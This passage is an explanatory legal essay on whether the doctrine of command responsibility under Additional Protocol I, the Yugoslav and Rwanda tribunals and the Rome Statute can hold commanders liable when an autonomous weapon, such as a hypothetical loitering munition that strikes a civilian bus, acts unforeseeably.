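# Command responsibility when an autonomous weapon's actions could not be foreseen

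## What does the law ask of a commander, and why do autonomous weapons make it difficult?

Under the law of war's doctrine of command responsibility, a court can punish a military superior for crimes that subordinates committed if the superior failed to prevent the crimes or punish the culprits. Courts developed the doctrine in the trials after the Second World War, and states wrote it into a treaty in 1977. It presupposes that both the superior and the subordinate who commits the crime are human. This makes it hard to apply to an autonomous weapon, which finds and attacks targets by itself once a person has activated it. It is hardest to apply when the weapon does something that neither its commander nor anyone else expected.

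### Breaches, war crimes and disciplinary offences

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Its main treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their later protocols. Additional Protocol I (AP I), a 1977 treaty covering international armed conflicts, contains the most important rules on attacks. *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (Gerald Mako, Lieber Institute, 2026) sets out the principles behind these rules. Attackers must distinguish military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect, and must keep trying to lower the risk to civilians, for instance by verifying their targets. Some states, including Turkey, never joined AP I, but the key rules of IHL also bind every state as customary law.

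Breaking one of these rules can have several legal consequences, which are easily confused. The widest is state responsibility. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), of the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, explain in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a state can be held responsible when its agent violates any IHL rule. The general rules on state responsibility do not require the agent to have been at fault, though the particular rule the agent broke may. Responsibility on this basis falls on the state as a whole, and no individual goes to prison for it.

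War crimes are the serious violations of IHL for which a court can convict an individual, and the gravest of them are called "grave breaches". One example in teaching material from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes IHL, is directly relevant to weapons that may hit the wrong thing: launching an indiscriminate attack in the knowledge that it will cause excessive civilian loss. Under this wording, the knowledge is part of the crime, so someone who launches the same attack without it has not committed this offence, however many people die.

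Armed forces deal with disciplinary offences themselves, and can reprimand, demote or discharge an officer without any court finding a war crime. AP I allows for this when the officer is a superior. Its official text, in the ICRC's *Article 86* (1977), covers "penal or disciplinary responsibility, as the case may be". A single strike can therefore lead to a claim against the state, a criminal trial and disciplinary action, or to just one of these. It can also lead to none, since civilian deaths do not by themselves prove that anyone broke the law.

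### Who answers for a subordinate

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be liable for crimes they did not order but let happen. Ordering a crime is a separate ground for liability. Masoud Zamani's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* traces the modern doctrine to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom a tribunal held liable for failing to prevent atrocities by his troops. That reasoning later informed Article 86 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (AP I).

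In outline, the doctrine has three elements, which the ICRC's *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act* and Zamani describe in much the same way. The first is a relationship between a superior and a subordinate. Formal rank does not settle whether this relationship exists. International tribunals have looked for "effective control", meaning the material ability to prevent or punish the subordinate's conduct. They have applied the doctrine to civilian leaders as well as officers.

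The superior must also have known of the crime, or had information pointing to it. Treaties and court statutes word this element differently, which matters for autonomous weapons. Additional Protocol I applies where superiors knew, or had information which should have enabled them to conclude, that the subordinate was committing or was going to commit a breach.

The last element is the failure to act. Under AP I, the superior must take all feasible measures to prevent or repress the breach, but only those within the superior's power. Article 87, the companion provision, sets out the underlying duties to prevent grave breaches, suppress them where necessary, and report them to the competent authorities.

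The ICRC stresses that command responsibility is not strict liability, which requires no fault. A commander is not a criminal simply because something terrible happened in the brigade. But prosecutors need not prove that the commander's inaction directly caused the crime. The tribunals have measured a commander's responsibility in proportion to the gravity of the subordinates' offences, but have declined to treat the commander as if he had committed those offences himself.

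All of this applies only to superiors, the term Article 86(2) uses. The commander is the superior who authorises or supervises the use of the weapon and has authority over the people who use it. The operator is the person who activates or monitors it. An operator with no subordinates falls outside Article 86(2), whatever the operator knew about the weapon, because the article concerns breaches by subordinates. A sergeant who runs a launch crew may be both an operator and a superior. Both the commander and the operator are human. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, which Aurel Sari (2026) quotes, defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system".

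Much of the writing on autonomous weapons blurs the line between commanders and operators. Bo and colleagues, for example, use "user" for everyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack with such a weapon. That makes sense for state responsibility, since the conduct of any of these people can make the state responsible. For command responsibility, commanders and operators have to be distinguished.

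### What an autonomous weapon is

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human performing those steps. After states had failed for years to agree on a definition, a group of government experts meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a formula by consensus on 4 September 2026. It covers a combination of weapons and technological components that operate together and can identify, select and engage targets with lethal results, without intervention by the human operating the system, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The formula is not binding so far. In November the convention's member states gave the experts two more years to draft and, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026),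 put off deciding whether the result will be a binding protocol.

Weapons could attack without a human choosing the target before they had software. A naval mine, for example, attacks whatever sets off its trigger. Mako's more recent examples are loitering munitions such as the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, which stay in the air over a designated area and attack once preset conditions are met. He places them on the blurred border between supervised and full autonomy.

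These weapons all use a target profile, which describes a type of target so that sensors and software can match it. The weapon's surroundings then trigger the attack, whereas a person triggers an attack with a rifle or a guided missile. Bo and colleagues conclude that the user may not know, when activating the weapon, what or whom it will strike, or exactly where and when. This uncertainty exists even when the weapon works properly, and commanders would have little need for a weapon that searches if they already knew the precise target, place and time.

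### Why its behaviour can surprise

Beyond this built-in uncertainty, an AWS may do things that its developers and users did not intend. One reason is that the battlefield differs from the test range. The people who set the target profile make assumptions about the circumstances of the attack further in advance than users of older weapons do. A sensor that worked well over dry scrubland may return quite different images from a flooded road at dusk.

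Another reason is that many recent systems rely on a learned classifier, a program that sorts sensor images into categories after training on large numbers of examples. No engineer wrote the rule it uses to distinguish a tank from a tractor. Testers can count the classifier's errors on test images, but the count does not show which features caused them, so it is a poor guide to how the classifier will handle images unlike those in the test. This is called the "black box" problem. Commanders usually understand the software less well than its developers do, and Zamani notes that in many advanced systems even the developers cannot fully explain a given output.

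Systems also interact. Mako expects swarms of drones that coordinate and change formation without human direction. In a network of sensors and weapons, one device may detect a possible target, another confirm it and a third attack it, and the devices in each role can change with the circumstances. Sari concludes in the EJIL: Talk! analysis that the combination of devices making up the weapon "cannot necessarily be determined in advance". If so, nobody can have tested every combination, even if each device passed its own trials.

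Speed takes away the chance to catch a system's errors, though it does not cause them. Human supervisors may have the power to override the weapon but no time to use it. They may also have no radio link, since one attraction of an AWS is that it works where the enemy has jammed communications. Experience with less autonomous systems is not reassuring. Mako cites reports that Israeli personnel in Gaza, who had to approve each AI-generated target, took about 20 seconds on average to do so.

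"Unforeseeable" can mean two things. Sometimes nobody could have predicted the specific act. Suppose trials had shown that a classifier labelled three in every hundred civilian lorries as armoured vehicles. No one could say which lorry the weapon would hit, or when, but anyone who had read the trial report could say that, with enough lorries and enough flights, it would probably hit one. In other cases nobody could have predicted even the kind of failure, because no test had produced it and no engineer had thought of it. For example, two systems from different manufacturers might exchange data in a way that creates a false target on an empty road.

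Zamani argues that the idea that commanders "should have known" risks losing its coherence when they neither control nor fully understand their weapons. This is persuasive when the kind of failure was unknown, but much less so for the lorries, where the commander knew the kind of failure but not when it would happen or which lorry it would involve. Whether a failure is of a known kind also depends on how specifically it is described. For practically any classifier, it is foreseeable that the software may misidentify a vehicle, but it may not have occurred to anyone that it could misidentify a vehicle with wet bicycles on its roof.

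### The bus

Discussions of autonomous weapons often use hypothetical scenarios. In July 2026 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) launched a compendium of such scenarios, set in realistic operations. UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026) introduces the compendium. The case that follows is also invented.

A brigade commander authorises the use of several loitering munitions against enemy armour, and a subordinate operator launches them. For two hours the munitions search a fixed area for armoured vehicles and attack any vehicle that matches the target profile without further human approval. One of them destroys a civilian bus and kills the passengers. Neither the commander nor the operator wanted to harm civilians, and an investigation later finds a cause that nobody, including the manufacturer and the testers, had predicted.

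These munitions fall within the experts' formula even though humans chose the area, the time and the type of target. Before the group adopted its text, its chair put on record the understanding that a system still counts as autonomous if people specify only a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to attack, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The chair contrasted this with a case in which the people planning the attack have identified a particular formation.

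The facts do not establish whether the commander had seen reports of misidentified vehicles in general, how much civilian traffic used the roads, or whether anyone could have recalled the munitions. They also do not establish whether the strike was unlawful. Bo and colleagues list this last question, whether an unintended harmful incident amounts to a breach of IHL, among the difficulties that unpredictable weapons aggravate.

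For the two individuals, the case divides into three questions:

- Is the commander liable as the superior of the weapon? This treats the munition as the subordinate and asks what the commander knew about it. Mako's own article pulls both ways here. He writes that command responsibility fails when applied to AWS because it was designed for human hierarchies, and also that it can reach a commander who should have known that "a system under their control" was likely to commit violations.
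- Is the commander liable as the superior of the operator? Here both parties are human and the doctrine is on familiar ground, but it needs a breach by the operator, who launched an approved weapon at what everyone took to be enemy armour.
- Is either of them liable as a direct perpetrator? The charge would then concern the authorisation or the launch itself, with no need for a subordinate, and the prosecution would have to prove the state of mind that the particular war crime requires.

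If all three answers are no, then no individual is criminally liable for the deaths on the bus. Writers on the subject call this a responsibility gap.

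## Does Additional Protocol I contain a "should have known" test?

The phrase "knew or should have known" does not appear in Additional Protocol I. The states that negotiated the treaty considered two versions of it and adopted neither. They chose the information test, which is narrower because it depends on information the superior already had. But a lawyer investigating the bus incident would probably start by asking whether the brigade commander "knew or should have known" what the munition would do. Zamani and Mako both use the phrase when writing about autonomous weapons, and an ICRC factsheet on command responsibility uses it too.

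### The wording of Articles 86 and 87

The first paragraph of Article 86 requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act, and to take steps against all other breaches that result from one. The second paragraph deals with superiors, and most of the argument in the cases has been about a few words in the middle of it.

The sentence begins by providing that a subordinate's breach "does not absolve his superiors" from penal or disciplinary responsibility. Because "superiors" is plural, a state can pursue both a company commander and the brigade commander above him for the same breach. The paragraph refers to a "breach" rather than a "grave breach", so it also covers violations too minor for a criminal court.

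Under the mental element, superiors are responsible if "they knew", which means actual knowledge. Judges can infer this from the circumstances. In rulings gathered by the Case Matrix Network, which compiles case law for war crimes lawyers, judges weigh the number of crimes, how long the crimes went on and how close the commander was. A senior position is evidence of knowledge but does not prove it.

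Superiors are also responsible if they "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that a subordinate was committing or was going to commit a breach. This is the only "should" in the paragraph, and it may be why people misremember the test. It concerns what superiors should have concluded from the information they had, not whether they should have looked for more. Suppose a commander has a report that one of his crews has been firing on ambulances, and fails to see that the crew will probably do it again. He had the information and should have drawn the conclusion. If no report or other warning ever reached him, the words do not cover him, even if a more diligent officer would have asked for a report.

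The commander must have been in a position to draw the conclusion "in the circumstances at the time". If he had four minutes under fire to read a message, the test is what he could have concluded from it in those four minutes, even though an investigator with six months to study it may find a warning there. He must also have failed to take feasible measures.

Article 87 requires states to impose duties on their commanders. These duties cover "other persons under their control" as well as the commanders' own troops, and include making sure that the troops know the rules. Under Article 87(3), a commander who "is aware" that subordinates are going to commit breaches, or have committed them, must take steps to prevent them and, where appropriate, start disciplinary or criminal proceedings.

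According to the ICTY, the UN tribunal that tried crimes from the Yugoslav wars, Article 87 does not supply the "should have known" element that Article 86 lacks. A duty to prevent breaches arguably implies a duty to watch for them, but in 2001 the tribunal's appeals chamber pointed to the words "is aware" in Article 87. It held that Article 87 helps to explain a commander's duties and that only Article 86(2) defines the criminal offence. A brigade commander who never teaches his crews the law of war neglects a duty that his state had to impose on him and may face disciplinary action, but that neglect alone does not make him guilty of their later crimes.

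Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, explains that Additional Protocol I differs from the statutes of the international courts because it concerns the obligations of states, whereas the statutes concern the guilt of individuals. The treaty also did not create a court, so a prosecutor needs a national court or an international tribunal, and each has its own wording of the test.

### What the drafters turned down

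The ICRC's draft of the treaty, sent to governments in June 1973, would have made superiors responsible "if they knew or should have known" of the breach. The United States proposed a milder version, "knew or should reasonably have known in the circumstances at the time". The diplomatic conference that negotiated the treaty from 1974 to 1977 accepted neither, as the ICTY (1998) recounted in its Čelebići trial judgment, though the final article includes the American proposal's phrase "in the circumstances at the time".

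Some delegations may have rejected a draft because of its wording rather than its substance. But the conference also rejected the American version, which had already addressed the obvious complaint that "should have known" invites judgment by hindsight. The final text also adds an information requirement that neither proposal contained, which is hard to explain as a change of style.

The equally authentic French text has no "should". It refers to "des informations leur permettant de conclure", or information enabling them to conclude. The trial chamber discussed the argument that the English text contains two requirements and the French only one, which it traced to a 1982 commentary by Michael Bothe and two colleagues. If a commander's staff held a 400-page trial report with a warning in one of its annexes, the report would have enabled him to reach the conclusion, which would satisfy the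 French text. Under the English text, a prosecutor would also have to show that he should have reached it, and a busy officer might have a reasonable answer to that.

Delegates noticed the mismatch between the English and French texts at the time. France's representative said that any difference was not substantive, and Canada's said that the English text had exactly the same legal meaning as the French. The ICTY accepted these assurances, but the judges noted in a footnote to the appeal judgment that both Bothe's commentary and the ICRC's appear to prefer the French text, as the broader of the two.

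The ICRC's *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977*, edited by Sandoz, Swinarski and Zimmermann (1987), carries some weight here because most of its authors attended the conference. But they attended as members of the ICRC's delegation, and the ICRC had wanted a stricter test than the one it got. In any case, the choice between the two language versions matters only for a commander who had some information, since neither version covers a commander who had none.

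### Yamashita and the other post-war trials

Prosecutors who want a "should have known" test can find better support in the trials that followed the Second World War than in Additional Protocol I. General Yamashita commanded Japan's 14th Army Group in the Philippines from October 1944 until September 1945, while his troops committed atrocities on a huge scale. The American military commission that tried him held that a commander could be criminally liable if such crimes were widespread and he made no effective attempt "to discover and control" them. It thought it "absurd", however, to consider a commander a murderer because one of his soldiers commits a murder.

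The word "discover" suggests a duty to look, but the UN War Crimes Commission, which published reports of the trials, was unsure. It thought that crimes so widespread could be evidence either that Yamashita knew of them or that he had failed in a duty to find out how his troops were behaving. It concluded that the law on the point "awaits further elucidation and consolidation".

Other judges of the period used stronger language. In the Hostages case, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried Field Marshal Wilhelm List, who had commanded German forces in the occupied Balkans. It held that a commander who fails to "require and obtain complete information" about events in his territory cannot plead that failure as a defence. In the Pohl case, another Nuremberg tribunal rejected the excuses of Karl Mummenthey, an SS officer who managed businesses that used concentration camp labour, saying "It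 was his duty to know." The French court that tried the industrialist Hermann Roechling attributed a superior's ignorance to "criminal negligence". A tribunal in Tokyo asked whether Admiral Soemu Toyoda, whom it later acquitted, should have learned of atrocities "by the exercise of ordinary diligence".

Half a century later, the trial and appeals chambers in the Čelebići case read these judgments in opposite ways. The trial chamber thought that they affirmed a duty to stay informed and might well support the prosecution, but that it also had to take account of what states had agreed in 1977. The appeals chamber said there was no consistent trend. It observed that the courts that spoke of a duty to know had also found that the accused was on notice. List had received reports of the crimes, the evidence showed that Mummenthey was fully aware of what was happening, and Roechling had walked past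 workers in prisoners' uniforms on his inspections. In Yamashita's case, the atrocities had gone on for almost 11 months, and the appeals chamber could not see how he and his staff had remained ignorant of them.

This account of the facts is convincing, but it is less convincing about what the judges wrote. The Hostages tribunal stated its rule about complete information in general terms. The appeals chamber's reading of the US Army's 1956 field manual is also generous to commanders. Under the manual, a commander is responsible if he should have had knowledge "through reports received by him or through other means", and the chamber took this to mean information he already possessed. But "other means" could as easily include an inspection that he never made. Because the post-war cases do not settle the matter, the wording of Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, became so important. The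 appeals chamber treated the Protocol as the clarification that the War Crimes Commission had been waiting for.

### Čelebići, Blaškić and Strugar

The ICTY applied its own statute, which the UN Security Council adopted in 1993, rather than Article 86(2) itself. The statute covered superiors who "knew or had reason to know" of their subordinates' crimes. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, had explained that "had reason to know" should have the same meaning as the information test in Additional Protocol I. The commission preferred the shorter phrase because it wanted judges to interpret the requirement objectively. The ICTY accepted that the two tests were equivalent, so its rulings are the best available guide to the treaty.

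Čelebići was a prison camp in Bosnia where guards killed and abused Serb detainees in 1992. The ICTY's *Celebici Case* (1998), a press release, records that the trial chamber sentenced the camp's commander, Zdravko Mucić, to seven years in prison and acquitted Zejnil Delalić, a Bosnian commander whom prosecutors had also accused of being responsible for the camp. The chamber held that a superior is liable only if "some specific information was in fact available to him" that gave notice of the offences. That information only had to show that he needed to investigate, even if it did not prove that crimes were happening.

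Another trial chamber of the same tribunal disagreed in March 2000, in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, who had commanded Bosnian Croat forces in central Bosnia when they massacred Muslim villagers at Ahmići in April 1993. The judges decided that Additional Protocol I had not changed customary law to make a commander liable only if he had specific information. In the passages that the Case Matrix Network reproduces, they accepted that a commander has a defence if he was diligent and still did not know, but not if his ignorance was "the result of negligence in the discharge of his duties".

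The Čelebići appeal resolved the conflict in February 2001. Prosecutors argued that a superior also has "reason to know" when he lacks information because he has seriously neglected his duty to obtain it. The ICTY's appeals chamber rejected this argument. It held that a superior is liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes, and that neglecting to find out about them is not a separate offence. It reasoned that convicting him for failing to stay informed about his subordinates' activities would come close to strict liability or liability for negligence. The chamber added that failure to set up a monitoring system might be a disciplinary matter. The issue did not affect the outcome for Delalić, because the trial chamber had found that he had no authority over the camp. The ICTY's *Appeal Judgement in the Celebici case* (2001) records that the appeals chamber upheld his acquittal.

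Under the ruling, a superior who has the means of finding out and deliberately refrains is still in the same position as one who knew. It also takes fairly little information to put a superior on notice. The information can be oral or written, and need not describe any particular crime. The chamber's example was a commander who hears that some of his soldiers are violent or unstable, or have been drinking before a mission. The chamber also cited the ICRC commentary, which mentions the tactical situation and the troops' level of training as possible sources of notice.

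Under Čelebići, the superior also does not need to have read the information, so long as someone had provided it or it was available to him. Later judges have been uneasy about this. The trial chamber in the case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander at Srebrenica, required "factual awareness of information" and warned that the test would otherwise move towards strict liability. The difference matters to any commander who has not opened the weapon test results his staff hold. Čelebići has greater authority because it is an appeals chamber ruling, but it too required judges to consider the superior's specific situation at the time.

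The information must concern the superior's own subordinates. The UN's tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR), whose statute had the same test, distinguished between knowing that massacres were happening across the country and having information that one's own men might commit crimes. In the Kvočka case, however, an ICTY trial chamber was willing to count "the absence of information" if it would suggest the need to inquire further. For example, a commander may need to inquire when a unit stops reporting after it enters a village.

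This brings the information test closer to "should have known" than the drafting history suggests. The Čelebići appeals chamber remarked that, if general information is enough to create a duty to inquire, there is "no material difference" between Additional Protocol I and the test in some of the post-war cases. For a commander who has a worrying report, the two tests will usually lead to the same result. They differ when he has no warning but might have had one if he had asked.

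The appeals chamber confirmed this position in Blaškić's own appeal in 2004, following Čelebići and endorsing a warning from the Rwanda tribunal that references to negligence in this area "are likely to lead to confusion of thought". Some confusion is understandable, since in ordinary speech an officer who ignores an alarming report is negligent. The tribunals instead treat his failure to draw the conclusion, or to make further inquiries, as equivalent to knowledge. They reject liability for carelessness in collecting information when nothing has yet put a commander on notice.

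The leading case on how alarming the information must be is that of Pavle Strugar. He commanded the Yugoslav army group that attacked a hill above Dubrovnik on 6 December 1991 and shelled the city's Old Town, a World Heritage site, during the attack. His forces had already shelled the Old Town in October and November, and the trial chamber accepted that he knew they might do so again. But it required a "substantial likelihood" or a "clear and strong risk", not just a risk, so it found that he had notice only on the morning of the attack, when the shelling was already under way.

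In 2008 the appeals chamber held that this required too much. It was enough that Strugar had "sufficiently alarming information putting a superior on notice of the risk" of crimes by his subordinates, if the information justified further inquiry. On that basis he had notice before the attack began, when he could still have prevented the shelling. (The Case Matrix Network's collection attributes the passage to the case of Miodrag Jokić, an admiral also prosecuted over Dubrovnik.) Strugar's case is the nearest precedent for a commander who orders a lawful attack knowing that it may go astray, although the risk in his case was that his gunners would shell the Old Town unlawfully, not that a shell might land there by accident.

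### The Rome Statute

The phrase "should have known" does appear in the Rome Statute, the treaty that states adopted in 1998 to create the International Criminal Court (ICC). Article 28 covers a military commander who knew of the crimes or "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" of them. The test for civilian superiors is more lenient: they must have known, or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes. Because the drafters wrote a test based on information for civilians, it is harder to argue that they meant the same thing when they chose different words for military commanders.

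The ICC first discussed "should have known" in detail in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia committed murder, rape and pillage in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. In June 2009 a pre-trial chamber, deciding whether the evidence justified a trial, read the phrase to cover a superior who had "merely been negligent in failing to acquire knowledge" of the crimes. It considered that commanders have an active duty to secure knowledge of their troops' conduct and to inquire, "regardless of the availability of information at the time". The judges relied on the drafting history, which they took to show an intention to be stricter with commanders than with other superiors.

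This is almost exactly the argument that the ICTY rejected in Čelebići. The pre-trial chamber acknowledged that the two tests differ but did not need to explain how, because it sent Bemba to trial on the basis of actual knowledge. The trial chamber convicted him on the same basis in 2016 and left the meaning of "should have known" undecided. The appeals chamber acquitted him two years later on the question of the measures he had taken. The active duty to inquire therefore rests on a passage that did not determine the outcome at any stage of the case.

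The pre-trial chamber also narrowed the practical difference by borrowing from the older tribunals. It suggested that a court could find that a suspect should have known if he had general information that put him on notice and was sufficient to justify further inquiry. An ICC prosecutor with such evidence would not need to rely on a duty to seek information. That duty would be decisive only against a commander who had received no information and had no system for receiving it.

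A careless commander faces more serious liability at the ICC. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, point out that Article 28 makes superiors responsible "for" their subordinates' crimes, whereas the older tribunals punished them for their own failure to act. They prefer the tribunals' approach because it ties a commander's guilt to what he did wrong. If the pre-trial chamber was right that negligence is enough, a commander could be convicted of murder as a war crime without having suspected that anyone was in danger. As a safeguard, Article 28 requires a causal link between the crimes and the commander's failure to exercise proper control, which the tribunals did not require.

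An ICRC teaching document treats the various formulas as one because they "essentially cover the concept of constructive knowledge", meaning knowledge that the law attributes to someone who may not actually have had it. That is adequate for an introduction to the subject but does not help with an unforeseen act by a weapon. In such a case the commander may well have had no warning, and the outcome could depend on whether he had to seek one.

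### Which standard applies to whom

Additional Protocol I binds most states, but not the United States, Israel, India or Turkey, which have not joined it. Its parties must repress breaches, but they do so in their own courts and under their own legislation, which need not copy the wording of Article 86(2). The United Kingdom is a party, yet its International Criminal Court Act 2001 uses the "should have known" formula from the Rome Statute. A British commander could therefore face a stricter test at home than the one in the Protocol.

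The Rome Statute binds the ICC and the states that have joined the court. The ICC can try people for crimes committed on a member state's territory or by its nationals, and for crimes in situations that the UN Security Council refers to it. The court's judges must apply the statute before any other treaty, so they would use Article 28 even if the commander's state had joined Additional Protocol I. The statutes of the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda governed only those two courts, both of which have closed. The tribunals' judgments do not bind the ICC or national courts, but judges and lawyers still rely on them as evidence of customary law.

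Current customary law is less certain than the tribunals' language might suggest. In 1998, the Čelebići trial chamber described custom as it stood in 1992, when the crimes took place, and declined to rule on its content at the time of judgment. The chamber mentioned the new Rome Statute in the same paragraph. A prosecutor could argue that custom has since moved towards "should have known", especially if many states have copied Article 28 of the Statute into national law.

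The best evidence against this is the ICRC's study of customary law, published in 2005, seven years after states adopted the Rome Statute. Under Rule 153 of the study, commanders are criminally responsible for war crimes if they "knew, or had reason to know" that subordinates were about to commit or were committing them and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures. The study found that this rule applies in civil wars as well as international conflicts, whereas Additional Protocol I covers only international conflicts. The study is scholarship rather than a source of law, and courts can depart from it. But although the ICRC had proposed "should have known" in 1973, it used the tribunals' wording when it recorded what states had accepted.

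The three written standards compare as follows.

| Standard | What the superior must have | Must he go looking? | Is negligence enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 86(2) | Knowledge, or information from which he should have concluded that a breach was under way or coming | Only once he has notice | Not for failing to collect information, though carelessly ignoring a warning can make him liable |
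| Statutes of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, as their appeals chambers read them | Knowledge, or general information alarming enough to justify further inquiry | Only once he has notice, but he may not deliberately avoid finding out | No; both appeals chambers rejected it as a basis for liability |
| Rome Statute, Article 28, for military commanders | Knowledge, or circumstances in which he should have known | Yes, according to the *Bemba* pre-trial chamber; the trial chamber left the point open | Yes, on the pre-trial chamber's reading |

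## Can a weapon be the subordinate whose breach the commander must foresee?

However a court words the knowledge test, the commander's knowledge must concern a subordinate's breach or crime. A prosecutor in the bus case would therefore have to name the brigade commander's subordinate before arguing about what the commander knew. The candidates are the munition that hit the bus and the operator who launched it. The operator seems the easier choice, but naming the operator would do little to help the prosecutor if the operator committed no crime.

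### The argument for treating a weapon as a subordinate

Buchan and Tsagourias argue in detail that a weapon can be the subordinate. They write about cyber weapons, but most of their reasoning also applies to munitions. Their example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that found the controllers of the uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant and destroyed many of the centrifuges by making them spin too fast and for too long. The plant's network was not connected to the internet, so the people who released the worm could not communicate with it once it was inside. They argue that when a weapon makes its own targeting decisions in complicated surroundings, nobody can say that the commander intended a war crime or knew that one would occur. They turn to command responsibility so that such commanders do not escape liability.

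Buchan and Tsagourias accept that the doctrine rests on a relationship between humans, but argue that the relationship between a commander and an autonomous weapon "resembles and replicates" it. A soldier makes decisions within limits that orders, training, supervision and military law impose. They call this arrangement a system of command and control, and argue that people are subordinates because they operate within it. An autonomous weapon also makes decisions within limits, though the commander imposes these by technical means rather than through the personal and institutional authority he has over soldiers.

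The commander must also have effective control, and they are more cautious about this requirement. A commander who receives live reports from a weapon, can change its instructions and can shut it down has effective control over it. If the weapon is inside a sealed network, or acts too quickly for anyone to intervene, they think the answer should depend on the evidence in each case.

When soldiers ignore orders, this suggests that their commander has lost control of them. Buchan and Tsagourias do not draw the same conclusion about a weapon that departs from its instructions. In their view, it is still carrying out the order but has processed information differently from the way the commander expected. They make an exception only for a "rogue" weapon, which pursues a goal outside the framework of command. The munition in the bus case was not rogue on this definition, since it was searching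 its assigned area for armoured vehicles when it hit the bus. If it had flown off and started attacking radio masts, the commander would not be liable for it under their theory. He therefore answers least for the weapon that strays furthest from his orders, as he does for troops who mutiny.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026) make a newer version of the argument in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*. They want courts to treat decision-support systems, which recommend targets to people, as "digital subordinates" that commanders must train and monitor. Their examples include the Israeli systems Lavender and Gospel. Training means designing the software to follow the law, testing it and correcting its errors. But they place the duty to discipline on the humans involved, because the software is not sentient and does not decide autonomously. This concedes much of their opponents' argument.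 The chain also already contains a human subordinate, because a person approves the strikes Lavender recommends, whereas nobody approves the loitering munition's choice of target.

Scharf and Bazzy would treat programmers and procurement officers as commanders too. Buchan and Tsagourias allow this for programmers only in very exceptional cases, and not at all for manufacturers or the officials who authorise a weapon for military use. International courts have consistently held that influence over subordinates, however strong, is not effective control.

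### Control over people and control over tools

In its 2016 judgment on Jean-Pierre Bemba, the International Criminal Court's trial chamber listed ten factors that may indicate effective control. Buchan and Tsagourias conclude that most of them apply to autonomous weapons. The table applies each factor to the loitering munition.

| Factor in the *Bemba* judgment | Does it fit a loitering munition? |
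|---|---|
| The commander's official position and actual tasks | Yes, though it describes the commander and not the munition |
| Power to issue orders, including orders to fight | Yes, if setting an area, a time and a target profile counts as giving an order |
| Capacity to ensure compliance with orders | Only while someone can monitor and override it |
| Capacity to re-subordinate units or change the command structure | He can assign the munition to another unit, as he can a lorry |
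| Power to promote, replace, remove or discipline members of the force, and to start investigations | He can replace it and have engineers examine it, but cannot promote or discipline it |
| Authority to send forces into action and withdraw them | He can send it, but can withdraw it only if it has a recall function |
| Independent access to the means of waging war, such as weapons | The munition is itself one of these means |
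| Control over finances | No |
| Capacity to represent the forces in negotiations | No |
| Representing the ideology of the movement | No |

On a generous count, the munition meets six of the ten factors, some of them only while the radio link works. The count is not decisive, because the judges offered the list as a guide, not a set of requirements. But the seventh factor is awkward for Buchan and Tsagourias, because the judges treated a commander's control over weapons as evidence that he controls his forces, which suggests that they saw weapons and forces as different things.

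Spadaro calls the factors "largely anthropocentric", pointing to ideology, promotion and discipline. Her better argument is that the factors that do fit autonomous weapons also fit ordinary ones. Commanders decide where to send a howitzer, when to withdraw it and what to use it against, and nobody suggests that a howitzer is a subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias could reply that a howitzer does not select its own targets. But this shows only that a commander has less control over an autonomous munition than over a howitzer, not that his remaining control amounts to command.

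Spadaro argues that control over a tool differs in kind from control over a person. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I supports her, since it refers to members of the armed forces and "other persons" under a commander's control. She quotes the law professor Marco Sassòli, who places combatants and weapon systems on different levels, as "subjects and objects", rather than on a sliding scale. Only a human combatant has legal obligations. Under the US Defense Department's law of war manual, too, the rules on attacks bind persons, and an inanimate object could not assume an obligation. If this is right, improving a weapon's software will not gradually make the weapon a subordinate.

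Commanders also control soldiers in ways that don't work with a munition. They can give soldiers general rules because they can count on them to have some common sense and basic morality, and they can threaten punishment when training fails. They can delegate authority to a sergeant because the sergeant then becomes responsible for how he uses it. Still, people readily think of autonomous weapons as agents. In a study Spadaro cites, staff at the Dutch defence ministry attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator. In 2019 the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons warned against anthropomorphising them.

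Spadaro accepts that the law could one day give machines legal personality, as it has for companies. Machines currently have none under international law. In *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, Coco (2026) also concludes that AI systems are tools and that controlling an algorithm is different in kind from controlling people.

### Can a commander punish a munition?

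Spadaro's second argument about control is that no commander can have effective control over a machine. Effective control means the material ability to carry out a superior's duties, which include punishing subordinates or referring them to the authorities, and no commander can do either to a machine.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the tribunals usually define control as the ability to prevent crimes or punish them, and have not always required both. In rulings that the Case Matrix Network reproduces, the Yugoslav tribunal's appeals chamber held in the case of Momčilo Perišić, a former Yugoslav army chief, that the ability to prevent a crime is not necessarily a prerequisite for effective control. If a superior who can only punish crimes may have effective control, one who can only prevent them might have it too.

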